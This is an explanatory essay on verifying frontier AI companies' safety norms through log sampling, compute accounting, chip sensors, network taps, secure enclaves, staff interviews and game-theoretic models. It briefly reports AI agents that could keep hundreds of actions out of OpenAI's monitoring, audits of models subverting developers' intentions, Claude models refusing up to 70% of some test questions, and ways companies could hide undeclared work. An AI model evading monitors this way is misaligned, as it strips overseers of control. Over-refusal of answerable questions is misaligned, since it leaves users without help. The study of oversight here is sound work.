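| Cap on a training run | No run used more than the permitted compute | Chip counts, power readings, checkpoints and training logs | Data centres and training records | The size and design of the next model |

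Testing before internal use is probably the easiest of these to verify, because the verifier only has to check the dates of testing and first use, and that both involved the same model. To check the model, the verifier can compare hashes, which are short numbers that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, so matching hashes show that the company tested the same model that staff later used. But the agreement has to define "before". Anthropic's policy lets its Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary internal use of a new model while an audit is still under way, and the company expects that the officer usually will. In that case, a verifier could confirm that Anthropic had followed its policy, but not that it had finished the audit first.

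Confirming that a company ran its tests is also far from confirming that the model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test settings.

Perhaps no company can prove the table's claim about incident reporting, because a company can miss its own incident for days, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. A fairer rule would require the company to monitor its systems in an agreed way and report whatever it found. Victims can also supply independent evidence, which is unavailable for most of the other norms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for investigating an incident, in which investigators read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might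 have encouraged the behaviour.

Outsiders can check staged release only in part, because they can see when a model goes on general sale but not whether selected customers have private access to it. The waiting period is the hardest of the five to check, since it depends on the purpose of work done entirely inside the company.

### Sampling the logs

A frontier developer runs far more jobs than any inspector could read about, so a verifier has to take a sample. The procedure has four steps:

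1. When each job runs, the company sends the verifier a hash of its record. The company cannot later change the record without changing the hash.
2. At the end of the period, the verifier picks hashes at random.
3. The company produces the matching records, including the code, the model used, the inputs and outputs, and the stated purpose.
4. Someone judges whether each job complied with the rule.

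If a fraction *p* of the logged jobs break the rule and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of jobs break the rule, checking 100 gives about a 63% chance of finding a breach, and checking 300 gives about 95%.

| Share of logged jobs that break the rule | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
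| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give the 96% figure in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and point out that the chance of detection does not depend on the total number of records. A sample of 300 works about as well for ten million jobs as for a hundred thousand, so sampling is practical even for the largest companies.

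The formula assumes that the checker recognises every breach they examine. Capability research can look so much like safety research that a checker might recognise only half. In that case, 100 checks would find a breach with a probability of 39% instead of 63%, and 300 checks would find one with a probability of 78%. The formula also treats all jobs alike, although one very large job can matter more than a thousand small ones. The verifier can allow for this by drawing chip-hours at random instead of jobs, so that a job that used a thousand times as much compute is a thousand times as likely to be drawn.

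The 63% and 95% figures don't apply to jobs the company never logged. If it logged a million jobs and ran another 10,000 without logging them, the verifier could read all million records and find nothing wrong.

### Re-running declared work

The verifier still has to check that the sampled records are true, and the most direct way is to repeat the work. For a training run, the verifier randomly picks a stretch between two checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For a finished model, the verifier runs it on the logged input and compares the new output with the logged one.

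Rerunning a model could settle one of the factual questions in a waiting period. If a log records that an older model wrote a piece of research code, the verifier can give that model the same instructions and random settings and see whether it produces the same code. A different result would suggest that another model wrote it.

A re-run calculation rarely matches the original exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences can grow in a long calculation. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on how close a result must be. Baker and colleagues also want further tests to confirm that the company performed the calculation it declared. Re-running one job in a thousand takes only about a thousandth of the original compute, but it has to be done on a computer both sides trust, since the company won't send its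 weights to a machine the verifier controls and the verifier has little reason to trust one the company controls. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart call such computers "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting is the main technical check on completeness. The verifier counts the company's chips, multiplies by the hours in the period, subtracts idle time and all the work it has confirmed, and asks whether the remaining chip-hours are enough to hide a breach.

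A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available over 14 days. If the verifier can account for 97% of these, about one million remain. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, the remaining hours amount to roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 100 days, the same 3% would come to about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1% of a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The verifier could therefore be confident that the company had not secretly carried out a run of frontier size. It could not be as confident that the company had kept to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the unexplained remainder would be as large as the permitted run.

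Accounting is much less useful for a waiting period. A remainder of one million chip-hours is enough to run the new model on 3,000 chips day and night for all 14 days. Experiments can use even less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of the innovations with less than about 10²¹ FLOP each. More than a thousand projects of that size would fit into the remainder. Scher considers computing on this scale effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which accounting has a better chance of catching.

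A verifier can attach sensors to the chips to measure idle time and confirm what the chips were doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test of this idea on a single Nvidia chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded the current for about 23 hours while the chip stood idle, answered prompts or trained a model. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted activity flagged whatever looked different. It caught nearly all the prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise, usually within seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

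The result is encouraging, but a data centre holds tens of thousands of chips and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. The method also needs reference recordings that contain all the permitted activities and nothing else. When a permitted activity was missing from them, the monitor usually raised constant false alarms, which at least revealed the mistake. Some other faults made it miss training without any sign of a problem. A verifier can guard against some of these failures by deliberately running some training and checking whether the monitor reacts. Two other experiments in 2026, which Kimpson cites, trained programs on labelled examples of both kinds of work. The programs classified ordinary jobs very accurately but were less reliable with new disguises.

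Even a perfect sensor of this kind would only distinguish training from other uses. That would help with a cap or a pause in training, but not with a waiting period.

### Recording and limiting the flow of data

A network tap is a device that copies or records the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one to go on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a hash of each message and send the verifier only the hashes, while the company kept the messages. A splitter in the optical fibre would give the company a copy of everything the verifier received, so the company could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the hashes. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes and the company would send the matching messages to a secure facility. Computers there would re-run the declared work, check that it produced those messages,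 and judge whether it complied with the rules.

Cankaya and colleagues' design covers only monitoring, the capture of evidence. It leaves to others the re-running and judgement that verification would also need. The tap would not stop anyone from running undeclared work inside the building, but it is meant to make getting the results out unrecorded very difficult, provided that guards or cameras ensure there is no other way out. No demonstration device existed when they published the design, though they expected one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

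Taps between the chips would reveal more, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions of these taps would require manufacturers to redesign network hardware, some of which is built into the same package as the chip.

An agreement could limit the flow of data instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough to send text to customers, but not to exchange the much larger volume of data that a big training run normally needs. An inspector would have to see the cables but would not need to see the code, and they think minor modifications to existing equipment would probably be enough.

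The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include similar limits, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. A company might therefore accept them for its own reasons. But researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so the permitted data flow would need regular revision, as the compute thresholds in existing laws do.

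### Transparency and security

The last column of the norms table shows why companies resist many of these checks. Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, use the same problem to explain why arms control has been so rare. Each side must see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but inspectors who see that much may also learn things that would help an enemy in a war, such as where the weapons are and how well they work. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement, even when both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through the inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

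AI companies' fears about outside evaluators are mostly commercial. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions their concern that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. An evaluator might need only an hour to explain a training method that took a year to develop.

Negotiators have sometimes found a way to check one fact while revealing little else. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched an American plant in Utah. The inspectors didn't have to tour the production line to learn whether a banned missile was coming out.

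Confidential computing tries to do the same for software. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work as follows:

1. The company and the verifier agree on a program and inspect its code.
2. The company sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the verifier sends its test questions in the same way.
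3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the program and releases only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail".
4. The chip adds a digital signature, which shows that the result came from the agreed program.

Confidential computing could remove most of the conflict between transparency and security for tests on a declared model. The company keeps its weights secret and does not see the test questions, so it can't prepare the model for them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software.

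A fixed program can compare a test score with a threshold, but it helps less when the verifier has to judge the purpose of a job. To decide whether a job was capability research, somebody usually has to read the code and the plans behind it. Scher suggests that an AI system could do this reading and report only possible breaches. The company and the verifier would both have to trust the AI reviewer, and someone would have to confirm that it had received the right code.

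An enclave also protects only what the company puts into it. To check whether the company left anything out, inspectors have to count chips, examine buildings and talk to people, all of which reveal some information.

The security of the chips themselves also matters. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but flaws in the physical design can require replacing the chips. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips could withstand a determined state. Weaker protection may be enough for checks among domestic rivals, because a company is a less formidable opponent than a state with an intelligence service,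 and its engineers might refuse to tamper with chips to deceive an auditor.

Hardware guarantees would go further by building the check into the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could report what the chip had done or block work that broke the rules. Rivals would have to trust it, so they might design it together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

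Inspectors would also have to test devices as they left the factory. If they tested one device in every thousand and a manufacturer had produced 1,000 faulty ones, the chance of sampling at least one faulty device would be about 63%, the same as for logs. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of such a device in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

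### What people can tell a verifier

Staff know things that no sensor can measure, above all why they ran a job. There are also many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the developer's paper for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Most would not know about every job, but a serious breach would usually involve several people.

A whistleblower channel works best if staff don't have to take the first step alone. The verifier could show employees, in confidence, the declarations that concern their own work, and meet regularly in private with each of them, so that a meeting would not single anyone out. It could also accept anonymous reports and pay for good information. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awards whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects because of their reports and has paid out more than $2 billion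 since 2010.

A verifier could also interview employees instead of waiting for someone to come forward. After a waiting period, it could ask ten researchers separately what they had used the new model for and compare their answers with the logs. The company could also have five or more employees from different departments sign a statement that no prohibited research had taken place. Neither method gives a percentage like the sampling formula does, because nobody knows how likely a given employee is to lie or to notice a breach. Both will also become less informative as AI systems take over more of the research.

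Resident inspectors can combine the records with what people tell them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers argues that auditors in AI companies could monitor a slowdown in much the same way, using existing logs, and that spotting a forbidden training run or research project might be "largely trivial". This is plausible for a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but too optimistic for research, where the auditors would need to understand the purpose of the work and would depend on the company's own logs being complete.

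A small trial in 2026 showed that such logs may have gaps. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI might have presented its logs in good faith without knowing that they were incomplete. It told the evaluators that it had repaired the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.

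On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the company's promise to provide checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted this during internal use. These claims are specific enough to verify, and Apollo will publish its methods and list the questions it could not assess. But it may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the programme but considers it much weaker than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

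Such access is still unusual. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

### What was ready by late 2026

Baker and colleagues sort the verification methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance with a rule on large-scale computing by itself, and using several would guard against any one failing. The table shows the state of each layer in late 2026.

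| Layer | What it can help establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model and program a chip ran | On sale and tried in a pilot, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Whether the data that chips exchange or send out matches the declared work | Detailed designs |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Whether chips are training a model, and how hard they are working | Laboratory tests |
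| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Anything that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Hidden projects and data centres | In use by governments, with uncertain effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues also count site visits as a supplement to the six layers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with the simpler method of comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business.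 That comparison might expose a furniture company with 10,000 AI chips, but it would reveal little about a frontier developer, whose line of business is AI research.

Scher and Thiergart examined three verification tasks. They thought inspectors could start locating and counting chips immediately if governments let them into the data centres. They thought it would be difficult to verify that known chips were not carrying out a large training run, because this relied on trusted computers that did not exist. They expected that there would soon be basic tools for confirming that a test had used the right model, but they doubted that the tests themselves could establish much about a model's safety.

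Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about regulating what data centres compute, which they rate as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers says auditors could begin now, but it assumes more access, with companies opening their logs and offices. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspectors must check even this work without learning the secrets. Scher and Thiergart write that greater access can often substitute for missing technology.

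Auditors could therefore check frontier developers' compliance sooner if the developers were willing to reveal more. Modest access might be enough to check a cap on very large training runs or a rule about testing before internal use. But to verify a waiting period in 2026, auditors would have to read research plans and question the people who wrote them.

A company that is unwilling to allow this yet can still preserve the evidence. For example, during its 14-day wait, Anthropic could send an outside body a hash of each job record as the job ran. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the research, and Anthropic could keep the records. If a secure facility became available two years later, a verifier could sample the records and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them. The verifier would still need other evidence that Anthropic had logged every job.

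## Whether rivals can keep such norms without a verifier

Verification costs money and exposes secrets, so developers have good reason to ask whether they could do without it. The American and Soviet navies had no outside inspector under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The argument that AI developers need one rests on four premises:

1. A developer gains by breaking the norm while its rivals keep it.
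2. Its rivals would probably not see the breach.
3. Nobody answers a breach that nobody has seen.
4. Rivals cannot credibly check each other, because each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying and the other's findings of bias.

If all four are true, each developer expects the others to cheat, and even one that would rather comply has a reason to cheat first. If any of them is false for a particular norm, rivals may be able to keep that norm without a verifier.

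### A repeated game between two developers

A simple game shows how likely detection has to be. Suppose two developers each decide every period, for example with each new model, whether to keep a norm. The table gives one developer's payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the norm | 5 | 1 |

In a single period, each developer does better by breaking the norm whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Assuming this is harsher than assuming the assurance game the developers say they are playing. But if the game repeats, a developer that breaks the norm today may lose its rival's cooperation later.

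Let *d* be the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now, *q* the probability that the rival detects a breach, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that cooperation breaks down in a period when both complied. After an alarm, true or false, both developers break the norm in every later period.

After a breakdown each developer gets 1 in every period. The total value of this, *P*, satisfies *P* = 1 + *dP*. While both comply, each gets 3 now and risks a false alarm before the next period, so the value of cooperation is *V* = 3 + *d*[(1 − *f*)*V* + *fP*]. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the amount a developer loses when cooperation ends:

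*V* − *P* = 2 / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*))

A developer that breaks the norm once gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. In return, the probability of a breakdown rises from *f* to *q*. Compliance therefore pays when *d*(*q* − *f*)(*V* − *P*) is at least 2, which simplifies to:

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*

| Value of the next period (*d*) | False-alarm rate (*f*) | Detection probability needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
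| 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Patient rivals who never raise false alarms need to catch only about one breach in nine to keep the norm. A verifier with a 20% chance of noticing an unlogged job would be good enough, but it would fall just short if 5% of honest periods ended in a false alarm.

False alarms count twice in the formula because they reduce both the value of cooperation and the protection that honesty gives. If the false alarm rate were 5% per period, two honest companies would cooperate for an average of 20 periods before a false alarm ended the arrangement.

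A developer can have a low *d* because it is impatient or because it thinks the competition might end soon. If it sees a 40% chance each period that somebody will win the race or that a government will take over the industry, its *d* cannot be above 0.6. To keep the norm, it would then have to expect at least two in three of its violations to be detected, even with no false alarms.

A verifier can help by raising *q* or lowering *f*. Rivals who can already observe each other well enough don't need one. The formula shows only that compliance can last, not that it will begin. If each developer expects the other to break the norm, breaking it is still the best reply.

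### When one breach wins the race

The game's most doubtful assumption is that a lone breaker gains only 2 more than it would by complying. If we keep *d* at 0.9 and *f* at zero but let the lone breaker earn *T*, deterrence requires a detection probability of (*T* − 3)/18. Rivals must therefore catch half of all breaches when *T* is 12, and even certain detection is not enough when *T* is above 21.

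A breach that produced a lasting lead in recursive self-improvement might be worth far more than that. In the game, the other developer punishes a breach by starting to race too, but this would do little harm to a company that had already won. A verifier that reported the breach a month later would be too late to change the outcome, so it would have to detect preparations or be able to block the forbidden work.

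The lack of a verifier is a reason to prefer norms under which a developer gains little from one breach. A developer that ignores a 14-day waiting period gets at most two weeks' extra use of one model, while one that trains in secret during a year-long pause might gain a whole generation of models on its rivals. The pause may do more for safety if everyone keeps it, but it needs much better detection of breaches.

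The threat of permanent retaliation is not entirely believable either, because both sides would soon want to cooperate again. If they retaliate for only three periods, a mistake does less damage, but cheating is also punished less. With *d* at 0.9 and no false alarms, the detection probability needed to deter cheating then rises from 0.11 to 0.41.

With five developers instead of two, a developer that notices a breach also has to convince the others, who may think it is trying to damage a competitor. The game also assumes that everyone knows what the norm requires, but two honest companies under a waiting period could disagree about whether a job was capability research. Each disagreement would have the same effect as a false alarm.

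### Norms that companies would keep anyway

A developer does not always gain by breaking a norm. If it keeps its models' written reasoning away from its automated graders, it can still use that reasoning as a warning of misbehaviour. Protecting its model weights keeps them from competitors as well as criminals. Following such norms is still a burden, but the developer gets part of the benefit even if its rivals do nothing.

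Some evidence comes from the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

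The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also happens to be good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On the security of model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds.)

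The scores measure how much compliance the public could see, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the companies hardly trained any models. The scores are better evidence that breaches are hard to see than of how many there were. Neither the companies nor the White House had set up a way to find out how many breaches occurred.

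Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Pressure from fellow members might explain the gap, but the members were also the leading developers, with more staff to write reports and more journalists watching them.

A promise to pause demands more of a developer than a promise to publish, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game's terms, Anthropic declined to be the only player complying, which has a payoff of zero.

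Anthropic published this change, so nobody had to detect it. A verifier inside Anthropic could not have saved the pledge, since the company's stated worry was what others would do. Proof that its rivals were also pausing might have helped, but their promises were too vague to check. This is only one case, and a company that no longer wanted to keep its pledge would also have cited competition. Still, the case fits the premise that complying alone puts a company at a disadvantage, and it suggests that a verifier is of little use until several companies have accepted the same duty.

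### Breaches that victims can see

Software breaches are easier to notice when they have victims. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies compete. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage and had no neutral inspector. Security firms working for the victims did much of the monitoring.

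One of these firms, FireEye, studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The firm recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), American security executives and government advisers said that Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise.

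The agreement can't explain all of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. FireEye attributes the change to causes including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public reports exposing its hackers, and American pressure. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014. Morrison (2019), in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, adds that press reports of coming sanctions appear to have prompted Beijing to send a delegation to Washington for four days of talks shortly before the summit. China therefore made its promise when detection had already become likely and it faced the prospect of punishment.

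FireEye had its own commercial interests. Fortune (2015) reported that its shares fell 23% when it missed its sales forecast. Its chief executive blamed the shortfall partly on the change in Chinese policy, but competitors said they had seen no drop in attacks. FireEye sells protection from hackers, so it loses business when hacking declines. That makes its finding more believable, but it may also have welcomed an outside explanation for disappointing sales.

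Porter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, thinks this kind of evidence helped the agreement survive. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017), he argues that without public proof of the general decline in hacking, a few ambiguous incidents could have dominated American politics. That would be a false alarm in the game's sense. He admits that his firm may have missed stealthier attacks, but doubts that hacking on the old scale could have continued without any security firm or victim noticing. He thinks private firms should supply information and leave governments to declare violations.

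The firms could often establish who had broken in, but not why. The agreement allowed theft that helped an air force but not theft that helped a civilian manufacturer, and stolen navigation software might help either. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. That November, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement (Reuters, *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement*, 2018). James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies disagreed with the Trade Representative and told Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think" the deal was holding.

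AI developers could probably do as well with a norm against letting their agents break into other companies' systems, because the victim may notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did in July. A waiting period raises the same question of purpose as the stolen software, but breaking one leaves no victim to report it.

### Breaches that nobody punishes

Nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about, though an employee with a bad conscience may reveal it. Even when people do see a breach, they may not act on it.

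The American chemical industry tried a shared code without penalties. In 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Its members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. These were conduct norms, which required a company to have a programme for reducing waste but did not set the size of the reduction. Members assessed themselves every year. The programme required no outside checks, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes.

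King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

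The slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Their study is therefore better evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. The study measured only emissions, and members may have become better at preventing accidents or protecting workers. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

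The emissions records were public, so fixing Responsible Care would have required someone willing to act on them, not just better information. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to regulate itself. The scholar Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

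King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business summary of his research, King writes that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties who check compliance. Two industries are too few to show how much each of these contributes. Nuclear power also had fewer companies than chemicals, and regulation limited competition among its companies. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete intensely.

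### Rivals as inspectors

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Each company reported faults in the other's models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests for invented facts, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help a simulated user do harm.

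Rivals can examine each other and publish unwelcome findings, at least when both agree and little depends on the result. In this case, a bad score did not lead to a pause or penalty. If bad scores had such consequences, each company would have a reason to exaggerate the other's faults, or the two might quietly agree to go easy on each other. Fair comparison was also difficult because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better.

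The exercise involved finished models, which any customer could also have examined, though less thoroughly. It did not reveal what either company was doing with its unreleased models. To check a waiting period, each company would have to open its research plans to the other's staff, and could not expect them to disregard what they learned. The premise that rivals cannot check each other is therefore too strong for released models but sound for internal research.

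### The Law Merchant

A third party can sometimes sustain honesty without any power to punish. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) analyses the Law Merchant, a system of private commercial law in medieval Europe. Merchants at the Champagne fairs in France often dealt with strangers, and a seller who promised good cloth and delivered bad might be far away before the buyer found out. Judges could rule against him but had little means of making him pay.

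In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns more. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, honesty can last even among people who never meet twice, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. If nobody knows anything about a new partner, everyone cheats. A judge can supply the missing information as follows:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
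2. If neither has, they trade.
3. A merchant who is cheated may complain, at his own expense, but only if he consulted the judge beforehand.
4. The judge determines what happened and awards damages.
5. The cheat may refuse to pay. The judge then records the unpaid judgment, and future partners who ask about him will not deal with him honestly.

The judge keeps records and settles disputes, but only other merchants punish cheats. For this to work, damages must be high enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile, but not so high that a cheat would rather give up trading than pay.

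The system can keep merchants honest even when cheating is far more profitable. In one example, a cheat earns 7 where an honest trader earns 1. Consulting the judge costs a third of an honest profit, complaining costs three times an honest profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. If merchants value profit in the next period at 0.9 of the same profit now, their future honest trade is worth (1 − ⅓) × 0.9/0.1 = 6. That just equals the extra 6 a cheat can make, so honesty still pays.

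Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who threatens to invent a bad record for an honest merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. Merchants may refuse if they expect one bribe to lead to endless demands, in which case the threat only loses the judge fees. Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to stop a merchant who has cheated from paying the judge to hide his record, and they did not solve that problem.

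Historians dispute the example of the Champagne fairs. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that judges who could not use force were enough in practice, although this does not affect the model's logic.

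AI developers could borrow part of the system. A small body could record incidents, hear complaints and publish its findings, and business customers, insurers and cloud companies could check the record before signing a contract. The body would not need the power to fine anyone. If a developer's agents broke into another company, the victim could complain to it, and a developer that refused to cooperate would have the finding on its record.

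But a merchant who receives bad cloth knows he has been cheated, while a developer doesn't know when a rival has ignored a waiting period. The developer would therefore never complain, and the judge would have nothing to record. Merchants could also punish a cheat by refusing to trade with him, but AI developers mostly compete with each other rather than trade. Customers would have to punish the cheat instead, and they might prefer its model because it was better.

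### Which norms enforce themselves

A norm is self-enforcing when each company keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside authority. The table applies this standard to the main candidate norms, assuming no verifier exists.

| Norm | Would a breach pay? | Who would notice? | Would rivals keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping reasoning from graders | Sometimes, but the company loses its own warning | Its own staff | Probably, while the warning is useful |
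| Staged public release | Often | Everyone, except for private access | Partly, if customers or governments object to a breach |
| Not breaking into other companies' systems | Rarely | The victim, in many cases | Largely, if victims can obtain damages |
| Reporting incidents that harm outsiders | Yes, it avoids embarrassment | The victim, in many cases | Partly, if concealment carries a penalty |
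| Reporting incidents inside the company | Yes | Its own staff | Probably not |
| Testing before internal use | Yes, it saves time | Its own staff | Probably not |
| Waiting period | Yes, by up to the length of the wait | Its own staff | Probably not |
| Long pause in training | Yes, perhaps decisively | Its own staff, and perhaps intelligence agencies | No |

Employees who suffer retaliation always notice it, but they usually need a court to do anything about it. A victim of hacking may need one too. Rivals without a neutral verifier can still have access to state courts, and several of these norms would be much weaker if no judge could award damages.

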